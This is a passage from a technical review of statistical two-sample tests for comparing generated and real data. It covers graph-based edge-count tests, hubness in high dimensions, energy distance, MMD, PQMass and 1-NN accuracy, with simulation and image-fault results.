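Chen and Friedman avoid most of this loss with the generalized edge-count statistic. Let R₁ and R₂ be the numbers of links within the real and the generated sample, E₁ and E₂ their expected values when the labels are shuffled, and Σ their covariance matrix under the same shuffles. The statistic is

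C = (R₁ − E₁, R₂ − E₂) Σ⁻¹ (R₁ − E₁, R₂ − E₂)ᵀ

The covariance matrix matters because of hubs. A shuffle that labels a hub "real" raises R₁ and lowers R₂, so R₁ − R₂ varies much more between shuffles than R₁ + R₂ does. A mean shift raises R₁ + R₂, but this increase is hard to detect in the sum of raw squares because R₁ − R₂ varies so much. C scales the sum and the difference by how much each varies between shuffles, which makes the increase easier to detect. With 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions and a mean shift of length 2, the sum of raw squares rejected in 28 of 100 trials and C in 71.

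C equals the sum of two squared z-scores, one for a weighted sum of the two counts and one for their difference. The weighted sum responds mainly to shifts and the difference mainly to changes in spread. If the true difference between the distributions is a pure shift, the z-score for the difference in counts adds only noise. For 80% power at the 5% level, a test based on C then needs about 56% more data than a one-sided test on the weighted sum alone.

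In Chen and Friedman's simulations, the loss of power for shifts was modest and the gain for changes in spread was large. The table shows how many of 100 trials rejected at the 5% level. The data were normal, with 50 points per sample, and the graph combined five spanning trees.

| Difference | Dimension | Links between samples | Generalized edge count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of length 0.8 | 10 | 47 | 34 |
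| Mean shift of length 1.4 | 50 | 73 | 59 |
| Mean shift of length 2 | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| Standard deviation 1.4 times as large | 2 | 41 | 56 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 times as large | 10 | 28 | 78 |
| Standard deviation 1.15 times as large | 20 | 18 | 80 |

The pattern also appears in data that are not lists of numbers. Chen and Friedman compared the weekday and weekend phone-call networks that Zhang and Chen later used. With three combined spanning trees, there were 508 links between weekdays and weekends, more than the 403 expected by chance, so the ordinary edge-count test would not reject. But weekdays had only 330 links among themselves when 504 were expected, and weekends had 149 when 80 were expected. Weekend calls seem to vary less from one day to the next, and C detected the difference.

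### Unequal sample sizes

Extra data can reduce the power of the ordinary edge-count test. In *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, Chen, Chen and Su (2016) drew 50 points from each of two normal distributions in 50 dimensions, with means 1.3 apart. When they doubled the size of one sample, the test rejected less often on every graph made of two to fifteen combined spanning trees. With five trees, the number of links between the samples moved further from its chance value, but its standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.85, more than the 1.22 expected from the larger sample alone.

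As in Schilling's variance formula, hubs raise the variance once the sample sizes differ. Chen and colleagues remove this effect by weighting each within-sample count by the other sample's share:

R_w = (n₂/N) R₁ + (n₁/N) R₂

If a hub with D links is labelled "real", about D·n₁/N of those links count towards R₁, and the weight turns them into D·n₁n₂/N². A hub labelled "generated" contributes the same amount, so to a first approximation the label no longer matters. In their simulations, the larger sample again gave more power.

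However, R_w loses the information about spread. When all links lead to the tighter sample, R_w is k·n₁n₂/N, almost exactly its chance value, whatever the two sample sizes. Chen and colleagues recommend R_w for mean shifts and the generalized statistic when the kind of difference is unknown. A developer usually does not know in advance what is wrong with a generator, so the generalized statistic is the safer default.

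### Changing the distance

Another repair keeps T and replaces the distance. Sarkar, Biswas and Ghosh (2018), in *On High-Dimensional Modifications of Some Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests*, call two points similar if they have similar distances to all the other points:

ρ(x, y) = average over the other points z of |dist(x, z) − dist(y, z)| / √d

Two points from the same sample, real or generated, have nearly the same distance to every third point, so ρ between them tends to 0. In the example from the notes, a generated point is 1.497 from a real point, while two real points are 1.414 apart, a difference of 0.082. Two generated points are 1.549 apart, which differs by 0.053 from the distance between a real and a generated point. With samples of equal size, ρ between a real and a generated point tends to about 0.067. Every point's nearest neighbour under ρ then comes from its own sample, and T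 tends to 1. Sarkar and colleagues prove that four points per sample are enough for the power of a 5% test to tend to 1 as d grows.

Computing each value of ρ requires a comparison with all the other points. That hardly matters for the small samples the method was meant for, but 20,000 pooled points require about 4 trillion steps.

The measure also has some of the weaknesses of ordinary distance. In one of their examples, half of the coordinates have variance 1 and the rest variance 2, and the second distribution has the two halves swapped. All three kinds of distance then have the same limit. T, the generalized edge count and ρ all performed poorly, although every coordinate has a different distribution in the two samples. Sarkar and colleagues solve this by transforming the difference in each coordinate, for example into 1 − exp(−|difference|), and averaging the results instead of their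 squares. The power of this version tends to 1 if the distributions of the individual coordinates differ enough on average.

If only the relations between coordinates differ, the average contains no information about the difference. *Interpoint distance based two sample tests in high dimension*, by Zhu and Shao, proves a similar limitation for the energy distance and for common kernel tests. A generator that gets every pixel's distribution right but the relations between pixels wrong can therefore pass these tests too when the sample is small. The same happens when only a few coordinates differ, and for that case the Carnegie Mellon University notes recommend a one-dimensional test on each coordinate with a Bonferroni correction.

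Rosenbaum's cross-match avoids the scale failure without changing the distance, because each point from the tighter sample can be in only one pair. In the example, one real pair and one generated pair have a total length of 1.414 + 1.549 = 2.963, while two mixed pairs have 2.993, so the shortest pairing matches points within each sample. But the difference is only 1%, and random variation easily hides it in moderate dimensions. In Chen and Friedman's simulation in 20 dimensions, where one sample's standard deviation was 1.15 times the other's, a test combining five pairings rejected in 10 of 100 trials.

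### Why hubs arise

Hubs form because some points lie closer than others to the centre of the data. The squared distance from y to x is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, with lengths measured from the centre, so a small |x|² makes x closer to every y. For normal data with variance 1, the standard deviation across points is √(2d) for |x|² and about 2√d for 2x·y. Both grow at the same rate, so this advantage does not fade as d increases. In low dimensions it cannot make a central point a hub, because only a limited number of points can have the same nearest neighbour.

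With 200 points and k = 5, each point is on average among the five nearest neighbours of five others, but by a normal approximation, a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average is a neighbour of about 32.

Zhu and Chen (2023) found this in simulations in *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*. They built the five-nearest-neighbour graph for two samples of 100 points and counted each point's links in both directions, which gives an average of ten. The five best-connected points averaged 17 links in five dimensions and about 50 in 500 dimensions. Bai and Chu (2023), in *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights*, cite earlier work which found that hubs are an inherent feature of high-dimensional data, not an accident of small samples.

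### What hubs do to the tests

Hubs inflate the variance of the within-sample counts, because that variance depends on the sum, over all points, of the squared number of links. A point with 50 links adds 25 times as much to this sum as a point with 10. When the two samples are the same size, hubs have little effect on the variance of the weighted sum. They mainly inflate the variance of the difference R₁ − R₂, the part of the generalized statistic that detects changes in spread.

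Zhu and Chen gave five of the 200 points the wrong label. The generalized test lost little power when the five were chosen at random or were those furthest from the centre, but its power collapsed when they were the five largest hubs.

Bai and Chu used two samples of 200 points that differed in mean and variance in 31 coordinates. With only those coordinates, the tighter sample had 956 links between its own points, compared with 497.5 expected, and the test rejected. After they added 969 coordinates with no difference, the count fell to 571 and the p-value rose to 0.39. They attribute the weaker result to hubs, which now formed in both samples, and to a 45% increase in the variance of the count. The larger variance explains only a small part of the change, because the excess of 73.5 links is 1.4 standard deviations with the new variance and would have been only 1.7 with the old one. Most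 of the change comes from the drop in the excess from 458.5 links to 73.5.

Two kinds of repair are available. Zhu and Chen change the graph. Ordinarily each point links to the k points with the lowest distance ranks. They instead minimise

(sum of the ranks of all linked neighbours) + λ · (sum of the squared numbers of links at each point)

so that linking to a hub costs more than linking to a slightly more distant point. A search that rewires one point at a time finds a good solution, though not always the best one. Power rose quickly as λ went from 0 to 0.3 and more slowly after that, so they recommend 0.3. In the new graph, the five best-connected points have about 22 links in 500 dimensions instead of 50. Since the construction never uses the labels, the permutation test remains valid.

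The robust graph made the generalized test better at detecting changes in variance and barely changed its power against pure mean shifts. The gain was small on real data. Zhu and Chen compared the starting points of New York taxi trips to Central Park in two consecutive quarters of 2014. With 30 days drawn from each quarter, the test rejected in 63% of draws with the robust graph and in 57% with the ordinary one.

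Bai and Chu object that rewiring can take a lot of computation, can destroy meaningful links, and does not apply if the graph itself is the data, as in a social network. They keep the graph and give less weight to links that end at a hub. For embeddings of images, where the graph is only a tool, rewiring seems acceptable, but anyone who uses it should fix λ before looking at the p-value.

### Treating the distortion as a signal

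Chen (2026), a co-author of the generalized, weighted and robust-graph methods, argued in *Cursive* that statisticians should exploit some of these distortions instead of correcting them. When two distributions differ in spread, the tighter sample gains links and the wider one loses them, and this pattern becomes clearer as the dimension grows. The information is lost only when a statistic adds the two samples' link counts, because the gain and the loss cancel. Chen finds the same cancellation in kernel tests, which average similarities over all pairs, and in methods for clustering and for detecting changes over time. In each case, the remedy is to keep the two quantities separate until the last step. Chen considers hubs, however, a harmful distortion.

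The main demonstration uses 100 points per sample in up to 30,000 dimensions. The standard deviation of the second distribution is 1 + 1/√d times that of the first, so the difference in each coordinate shrinks as the dimension d grows, reaching 0.6% at 30,000 dimensions. The generalized test kept a power of almost 1 throughout, while the ordinary edge count, the energy distance and a kernel test lost much of their power.

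In this design, the total difference between the samples does not shrink as d grows. The average squared length of a point differs between them by about 1.1 standard deviations at every large d, so a t-test on the squared lengths would also reject almost every time. The advantage of the generalized test is that the user doesn't need to know that the lengths differ.

Chen also applies the idea to evaluating generators, using a score that combines six standardised components. Some components respond when the two within-sample quantities move together, and others when they move apart. In a test on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, FID gave a better score to unrecognisable images than to real held-out ones, because the researcher had optimised the unrecognisable images to match the averages and covariances that FID compares. The combined score correctly rated the real images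 as better.

### Does low intrinsic dimension solve the problem?

A common reply is that real data do not fill the space they sit in. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of directions in which a point can move while still looking like the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study*, list published estimates:

| Images | Coordinates | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
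|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3,072 | 11 to 23 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

These numbers are evidence against complete concentration. The theory requires most coordinates to be only weakly related, but the pixels of a photograph are strongly related. If the data behave like 20 independent directions, squared distances vary by about √(2/20), or 32%, instead of 2.6%. A point's nearest neighbour is then clearly closer to it than a typical point is, and may well be similar to it. Wang and colleagues also designed a neural-network test whose error bound depends on the intrinsic dimension and only weakly on the number of coordinates.

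But even when the intrinsic dimension is 20, halving that error bound takes about a thousand times as much data for densities with two derivatives. The scale failure is also already substantial in 20 dimensions. In Chen and Friedman's simulations, the ordinary edge count rejected in only 28 of 100 trials in 10 dimensions and 18 in 20, while the generalized one rejected in about 80. For the ImageNet estimates of 26 and 43 dimensions, the sphere calculation gives about 4 × 10⁸ and 7 × 10¹³ points, so no realistic test sample would fill the outer region.

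The reply also depends on the generated data lying on the same surface as the real data. Suppose a generator reproduces the distribution of real images perfectly but adds independent noise with variance τ² to each of the 3,072 pixel values. The noise adds about 3,072τ² to the squared distance between a generated and a real image, and twice that to the squared distance between two generated images. If 3,072τ² is large compared with the differences between an image's smallest squared distances to other images, almost every image, real or generated, has a real nearest neighbour. With samples of equal size, T is again close to 1/2.

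Collecting more images does not help here, although it would if the generator's outputs lay on a smooth surface of their own. More real images make the real surface denser, but the noise differs from one generated image to the next and spreads over thousands of directions that no sample can fill. Counting separately for each sample reveals the fault, because T₁ is near 1 and T₂ is near 0.

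## Simulations in which the truth is known

The theory describes limits as the number of points or dimensions grows. To find out how a test behaves with a few hundred points, researchers choose both distributions themselves, draw samples from them many times and count how often the test rejects. The share of rejections estimates the test's power if the distributions differ and its level if they are equal.

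### Schilling's tables

Schilling drew 100 points per sample from normal distributions in one to ten dimensions. The second distribution had either a shifted mean or a standard deviation above 1 in every coordinate. He ran 100 trials of each setting at the 5% level. The table shows the number of trials in which the test rejected the null hypothesis, the power predicted by large-sample theory, and the result for V, the weighted statistic designed for the specific difference being tested.

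| Difference | Dimension | T, k = 1 | T, k = 2 | T, k = 3 | Theory for T, k = 3 | V, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 72 |
| Mean shift of 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 21 | 26 | 29 | 100 |
| Mean shift of 0.75 | 5 | 38 | 50 | 66 | 73 | 97 |
| Mean shift of 1 | 10 | 43 | 61 | 67 | 97 | 100 |
| Standard deviation 1.3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 84 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 72 |
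| Standard deviation 1.2 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 41 | 90 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 70 |

With 100 trials, the standard error of a rejection rate is up to 5 percentage points, so T's 7 rejections are consistent with the 5 expected by chance. T therefore had no measurable power in ten dimensions against a standard deviation of 1.1. The samples did contain evidence of the difference, since V rejected in 70 trials.

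Theory and simulation agree in one and two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the theory for k = 3 predicts 97 rejections for the mean shift, but the simulation gave 67, a gap far larger than the standard error. The theory assumes that a point's neighbours are close enough that the densities hardly change between them. Schilling explains that the width of a neighbourhood is of order (k/N)^(1/d). With k = 3 and 200 pooled points, that is 0.015 in one dimension and 0.66 in ten. For standard normal data in ten dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 2.2 away, more than twice the shift the test has to detect, so the neighbour's label is only weak evidence about which sample is more common at the point.

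Extra neighbours also helped less in higher dimensions, because each one lies further away. Schilling still thought using more than three neighbours would have raised the test's power in every setting, most of all in one and two dimensions.

### Tests that average all the distances

T uses only the closest pairs of points. Its main rivals use every pair. The energy distance between P and Q is

D² = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

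where X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, and E stands for the average. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. To estimate it, one replaces each term with the average over the available pairs.

In the example with eight points, the average distance is 3.738 between a real and a generated point, 2.500 between two real points and 2.583 between two generated ones. The estimated energy distance is therefore 2 × 3.738 − 2.500 − 2.583 = 2.39. Only 4 of the 70 labellings give a value at least as large, so p = 0.057, compared with 0.54 for T with k = 1. The permutation test on the two averages gave the same p-value, but a test based on the energy distance also detects every other kind of difference once the samples are large enough.

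The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel is a function that gives each pair of points a similarity, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/γ²). Then

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

The bandwidth γ determines which distances matter. Two points half a bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.78, which falls to 0.37 at one bandwidth and 0.0001 at three. With a small γ only close pairs contribute, much as in a neighbour count. With a very large γ the formula reduces to about 2|μ₁ − μ₂|²/γ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means, so the test detects little except a difference between them. Most users set γ to the median distance in the pooled sample, a rule known as the median heuristic. Stone notes that the energy distance is an MMD with −|x − y| as the kernel.

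Ball divergence compares counts instead of averaging distances. Banerjee and Ghosh (2022), in *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence*, take every pair of points from the same sample and draw the ball centred on one that just reaches the other. They square the difference between the share of the remaining real points inside the ball and the share of the generated points inside it. The statistic is the average of these squared differences over pairs of real points plus the average over pairs of generated points. In the example, the ball around the real point 0 that reaches 2.5 contains one of the two remaining real points and none of the four generated ones, so it contributes 0.5² = 0.25.

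This statistic detects the differences in spread that T misses in high dimensions. If the generated points are more widely spread, a ball around a real point that reaches another real point contains no generated points, while the share of real points inside is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its square averages 1/3. Banerjee and Ghosh prove that the permutation test's cut-off is at most 2/(3α(n − 2)), where n is the size of the smaller sample. At the 5% level, this bound falls to 1/3 with 42 points per sample. With at least that many, the power tends to 1 as the dimension grows, provided that the average difference per coordinate, in mean or in variance, does not shrink to zero.

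### How the chosen difference decides the result

To show the effect of dimension, an experimenter must choose how to extend a difference to more coordinates. If the real mean is 0 and the generated mean is 1 in one dimension, the generated mean in d dimensions could be (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found both choices in earlier papers on MMD, with no justification for either. Power hardly fell as the dimension grew when every coordinate was shifted, but it fell fast when only one was.

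They propose keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension d grows, because it governs how hard the testing problem is. For normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared length of the shift. A shift of (1, 0, …, 0) gives 1/2 whatever the dimension, but a shift of (1, 1, …, 1) gives d/2, so the problem gets easier as d grows.

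With the divergence held constant, the power of MMD fell as the dimension d grew, in all three experiments and at every bandwidth tested. One experiment shifted a normal distribution, another shifted a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails), and a third gave one coordinate a variance of 4 instead of 1. For the normal shift with the median heuristic, MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The noise in its estimate shrinks only like 1/√d, so a hundredfold increase in dimension makes the signal ten times weaker relative to the noise. Bandwidths much smaller than the median make MMD² shrink exponentially with d. For the Laplace data, the median heuristic's bandwidth was too small, and bandwidths of order d instead of √d gave more power.

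Some of this loss is unavoidable. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that the energy distance and Gaussian MMD have the same large-sample power against a difference in means as high-dimensional tests designed only to detect one. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, no test does better without more information about the shift. The result holds for any bandwidth larger than the median heuristic's choice.

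The same caution applies to Schilling's table, where T seems to improve with dimension against mean shifts. He took the shifts from Friedman and Rafsky's study so that readers could compare the results, and these shifts grow with dimension. The divergence rises from 0.045 in one dimension to 0.5 in ten. In the rows for the standard deviation, the divergence rises only from about 0.08 to 0.10 over the same range, and the rejections with k = 3 fall from 16 to 7.

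A simulation can rank tests only for the differences the experimenter included. It can't show how often those differences occur in the output of real generators. Anyone who proposes a new test also chooses the examples.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Banerjee and Ghosh compared ball divergence with T (using k = 3), the spanning-tree test, the energy distance, MMD and Biswas and Ghosh's test based on average distances. They ran 500 trials per setting, in up to 1,024 dimensions. They tried ball divergence with the ordinary distance and with distances that transform the difference in each coordinate before adding up the results, for example to 1 − exp(−t/2), where t is the squared difference.

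| Difference | Points per sample | What did best | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean shifted by 0.15 | 50 | Energy distance and MMD | Behind them, similar to ball divergence |
| Every variance 1.1 instead of 1 | 50 | Ball divergence, Biswas and Ghosh | Power near 0 in high dimensions |
| Normal coordinates against t-distributed ones with the same variance | 50 | Ball divergence with transformed distances | Well behind |
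| Stronger correlation between nearby coordinates | d + 5 | T and the spanning tree, well ahead of tests that average distances | Among the best |

The correlation example resembles a generator that gets only the relations between pixels wrong. The average squared distance is 2d both within each sample and between the samples, so a test that averages distances can barely detect the difference. T had much more power, but only because the sample size grew with the dimension. With a fixed sample size, all the tests did badly.

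They also ran the tests on two real datasets in which the groups are known to differ. One records the activity of 2,000 genes in 40 tumour samples and 22 normal samples of colon tissue. Every test rejected on the full data, so they drew random subsets. The energy distance, MMD and ordinary ball divergence already had very high power with 15 samples in total, and T rejected every time with 18 or more. On the other dataset, which has lightning measurements with 637 coordinates, ball divergence with transformed distances did best, and T was the best of the remaining methods overall.

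Banerjee and Ghosh designed some of the tests they compared, so a comparison by people without a method of their own is more informative. The largest recent one is *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026). Their earlier review, *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, covered 118 methods but compared only their theoretical properties. The new study ran 36 of the most promising ones on simulated data with 2, 10 or 50 variables and 50 to 1,000 observations in total, repeating each setting 500 times. The distributions differed in mean, spread, correlation, skewness or tail weight.

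Stolte and colleagues simulated each statistic for two samples from the same known distribution and found the value that it exceeded 5% of the time. They then counted how often the statistic was more extreme than this value when the distributions differed. They didn't report power, because some of the methods are not tests and permutation tests for the rest would have taken too long. In practice, testers don't know the common distribution and have to calibrate the test on the data, so the actual power could differ from these rates.

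When results were averaged over all settings, a family of tests that generalises the energy distance came first. Zhang and Chen's edge-count test, run on a graph of five combined spanning trees, came second, and another method based on averaged distances came third. The statistic in Zhang and Chen's test is the larger of a weighted count and the difference between the two within-sample counts. T with five neighbours did fairly well but was slow, apparently because of how the software builds the graph, since other graph tests were among the fastest. A test based on a nearest-neighbour classifier did particularly badly. It trains the classifier on part of the data to tell the samples apart and uses its accuracy on the rest as the statistic, which leaves fewer points for the comparison.

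No method was best everywhere. It took four to six methods for at least one to be nearly as good as the best in 90% to 95% of the settings. A tester who runs all of them has to correct for multiple testing, which reduces the power gained.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rules. Stolte and colleagues gave a method the worst possible score wherever its software failed. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one sample must be moved to match the other, ranked near the bottom partly because the program they used can't handle samples of unequal size. A test that counts points in a grid of cells also ranked near the bottom, because the number of cells became unmanageable at 50 variables, the highest dimension in the study and well below that of most image data.

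### PQMass and simulated physics

PQMass, a test that Lemos and colleagues developed, also counts points in cells, but the tester can fix the number of cells in any dimension. It works as follows:

1. Choose some points at random as reference points, for example 100.
2. Assign every remaining point to its nearest reference point. This divides the space into 100 cells.
3. Count the real points (r) and generated points (g) in each cell, leaving out the reference points.
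4. If the remaining samples are the same size, add up (g − r)²/(g + r) over the cells. For unequal samples, compare each count with the one expected from the sample sizes.
5. Compare the total with a chi-square distribution, whose number of degrees of freedom is one less than the number of cells.

With 100 cells and 2,048 points per sample, a cell holds about 20 points from each sample. If the distributions are equal, the total is about 99 with a standard deviation of 14, and the test rejects at the 5% level above 123. Suppose a generator misses an isolated group that makes up 10% of the real data. About five reference points usually fall in that group, and their cells contain about 200 real points and no generated ones. This adds about 200 to the total, or 14 standard deviations. T with k = 1 needs about 3,600 pooled points to detect the same fault with 80% power. But PQMass can miss a group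 so small that it contains no reference point, because the group then shares its cells with other data.

The result depends on which reference points the program happens to choose, so users often repeat the test many times and take the median p-value. Stone points out that the median is no longer evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the distributions are equal, so a threshold of 0.05 no longer means a 5% false-positive rate. Doubling the median before applying the threshold keeps the rate at or below 5%. *MIRA* (2026), which introduces a related score, argues that the p-value is too sensitive to the samples to be used for comparing models.

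Physicists use such tests because they can simulate the process they are measuring and so know the true distribution. Cosmologists, for example, simulate many possible measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The standard chi-square test needs the inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from these simulations. *Beyond χ²* (2026) explains that this inverse doesn't exist if there are too few simulations for the number of measured values. PQMass still works in that case because it doesn't need a covariance matrix.

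*Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts* (2024) uses PQMass to check a method that corrects a faulty generator of galaxy images step by step. The corrected generator should match a known target model. After each step, the paper compares 2,048 samples from the generator with 2,048 from the target, using 100 cells, and repeats the comparison with five independent sets. A perfect correction would give a PQMass value near 99. With real telescope images, the target would be unknown.

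Simulations with a known truth can also show that a test is miscalibrated. In Williams's particle-physics simulations, for example, the Bickel-Breiman test rejected correct densities too often. Real data alone would not have revealed this, because a rejection could equally have meant that the density was wrong.

### Altered images

Experimenters can also create a known difference between two samples of real images by damaging one of them. Stone did this with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to evaluate PTED, his software for a permutation test on the energy distance. He compared 2,048 untouched images with 2,048 different images that had a single fault, which he gradually made worse. He either added random noise to every pixel, removed one class of image (the zeros, in MNIST) or blended random pairs of images.

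The comparison included MMD with the median heuristic, PQMass, FID, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test along the direction in which the data vary most. It also included the feature likelihood divergence (FLD), which fits a mixture of normal distributions to one sample and measures how likely the other sample is under it. FID and FLD do not give p-values, so Stone looked for a clear change from their values for undamaged images. The table shows the results for MNIST.

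| Fault | Methods that responded | Methods that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Energy distance, MMD, FID, FLD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, PQMass |
| Missing zeros | Energy distance, MMD, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | FID, FLD |
| Blended pairs | Energy distance, MMD, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, FID | FLD |

FLD scores improved slightly the more Stone blended the images, on both datasets. The other results on CIFAR-10 were similar to those on the digits, except that FID did not detect the noise and FLD responded to it much less. The missing class was also harder to detect on CIFAR-10, probably because the classes of photographs overlap more than the digits do. Stone seems to have computed FID and FLD on the pixels, whereas developers normally compute them on embeddings, so these failures may not carry over to normal use.

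PQMass probably missed the noise because it assigns each image to the cell of its nearest reference point. Independent noise adds about the same amount to an image's squared distance from every reference point, so the nearest one usually stays the same. If a reference point is itself a noisy image, it is further from all the other images, and its cell loses real and generated images alike. The counts remain balanced in either case.

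Noise changes the energy distance only slightly, because its effects on distances within and between the samples nearly cancel. With 2,048 images per sample, that change was enough for the test to reject at about the level where the noise became visible.

Stone did not include T in the comparison. The earlier theory suggests that T would stay near 1/2 under strong noise and so miss that fault. It also suggests that if the zeros are missing altogether and form a separate cluster, T with k = 1 would have about 85% power with these 4,096 images, and more with a larger k.

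Stone observes that each method was either about as sensitive as the others or failed completely. He concludes that consistency against every difference matters more than a little extra sensitivity. His results support this for the faults he created, but he chose those faults and wrote one of the programs. He also notes that his own method may miss a small change that moves images off the surface where real images lie, because such a change may be obvious to a viewer but barely alter the distances between images.

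The energy distance was also fast. With 2,048 images per sample, the CIFAR-10 test took 0.03 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.8 seconds for PQMass and 31 seconds for FLD. For larger samples, Stone measures distances only to a subset of the points, called landmarks. Using 512 landmarks from 8,192 points made the test almost ten times as fast with hardly any loss of power. The test remains exact because the program shuffles the landmarks' labels separately from those of the other points.

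### One far outlier

The test missed Stone's single outlier among 100 points, however far out he put it, because the outlier's distance cancels in the formula for the energy distance. An outlier at a large distance L from everything else adds 2L/100 to the term for distances between the samples, and the same amount to the term for distances within the generated sample, which the formula subtracts. In the example with eight points, moving the generated point at 8 to 800 leaves the energy distance unchanged at 2.39.

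If the real and generated distributions are equal and two samples of 100 points contain four outliers between them, all four fall in the generated sample 6% of the time. With five outliers, the probability is 3%. A test that counts outliers therefore needs at least five in the generated sample and none in the real one to reject at the 5% level. A generator that fails badly once in a thousand images produces about five such failures in 5,000 images, so a test with 2,048 images would usually miss the problem.

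## Nearest-neighbour accuracy as a score for generators

Developers who want a score instead of a test often use 1-NN accuracy. They pool equal numbers of real and generated points, predict each point's label from its nearest neighbour among the others, and report the percentage of correct predictions. This is the coincidence statistic T with k = 1, because a prediction is correct exactly when a point and its nearest neighbour have the same label. In the example with eight points, it is 50%. The results on variance, detection thresholds and dimension therefore apply to the score.

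If the two distributions are equal, the expected accuracy is just under 50%. A higher accuracy means the samples are partly separated. An accuracy well below 50% also indicates a fault, because generated points then lie closer to the real ones than independent draws would. If a generator reproduces every image in the comparison sample, each image has a copy with the opposite label at distance zero, and the accuracy is 0%.

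### The real and generated halves

The overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real points and the accuracy on generated points (T₁ and T₂ in the discussion of high dimensions). Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, recommend looking at each separately, because opposite faults can cancel in the average.

| What the generator does | Accuracy on real points | Accuracy on generated points | Overall |
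|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real distribution | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reproduces the comparison sample | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misses a separate mode with 10% of the data | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Collapses towards the centres of the real modes | low | high | usually above 50% |
| Adds strong noise to perfect images | near 100% | near 0% | near 50% |

The row for the missing mode uses the large-sample limit. Real points in the missing mode always match their neighbours, and the other real points match 47.4% of the time because generated points slightly outnumber them. When the two samples are the same size, the two halves have the same limit, however the samples differ. A clear gap between the halves therefore means that neighbours are still far apart and that one sample is more tightly packed than the other.

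Copying the training set usually goes unnoticed when the comparison sample is held-out data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) mention one exception in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, which is that a large generated sample will repeat memorised images. If a generator draws 2,000 images at random from 2,000 memorised ones, about 63% of its images have a duplicate in the sample, and the overall accuracy against held-out data is about 69%. If it draws 2,000 from 200,000 memorised images, only 1% have a duplicate, and the accuracy stays close to 50%.

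### Classifier two-sample tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab studied a general method that includes 1-NN accuracy as a special case. They train a classifier of any kind to tell real from generated points on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than guessing. The number of correct predictions among m test points then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so the test needs no permutations. With 1,000 test points, it rejects at the 5% level when the accuracy exceeds 52.6%, and it has 80% power if the classifier's true accuracy is about 54%.

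More training data makes the classifier better but leaves fewer points for the test. 1-NN accuracy avoids this trade-off by leaving out one point at a time, so every point serves as both a neighbour and a test case. However, as with Friedman and Steppel's counts, the binomial formula no longer applies.

Another difference from 1-NN accuracy is that the nearest-neighbour version in their paper takes a majority vote among k neighbours, where k is the square root of the number of training points. A majority vote can exploit small differences better. For the missing mode, the best possible classifier labels everything outside the mode as generated and is right 55% of the time, compared with 52.6% for a single neighbour. But a majority vote needs enough training data to find the mode.

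Lopez-Paz and Oquab also applied the method to text. They used a small neural network to compare papers on different topics, such as neuroscience and Bayesian inference, from 5,903 articles published at a machine-learning conference. At the 1% significance level, the test detected a difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of topics. When both samples came from the same topic, it wrongly detected one in 0.2% of trials.

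Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments on generated images showed that the results depend heavily on how the images are represented. They trained generative adversarial networks of various sizes for 1 to 200 passes through the data, on photographs of bedrooms and of faces, and compared the output with 10,000 held-out images. On raw pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. They then represented the images with features from ResNet-34, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, so that the tests would depend on features of natural images. With this representation, the scores ranked the generators, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using them to select models and to decide when to stop training.

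### Controlled faults

Xu and colleagues tested which scores respond correctly to faults of known size. They used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and about a million bedroom photographs. They compared samples of 2,000 images each and repeated each experiment five times. They computed 1-NN accuracy, MMD, the Wasserstein distance and FID on both pixels and ResNet-34 features. They also included the Inception Score, which measures how confidently a classifier labels each image and how varied the labels are, and a variant called the Mode Score.

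- **Mode collapse.** They divided the training images into 50 clusters and, in one of two real samples, replaced the images of more and more clusters with the cluster's average. On ResNet features, all the scores got worse, as they should. On pixels, the Wasserstein distance improved. The overall 1-NN accuracy rose correctly in both cases, but the accuracy on real images fell while the accuracy on the altered ones rose.
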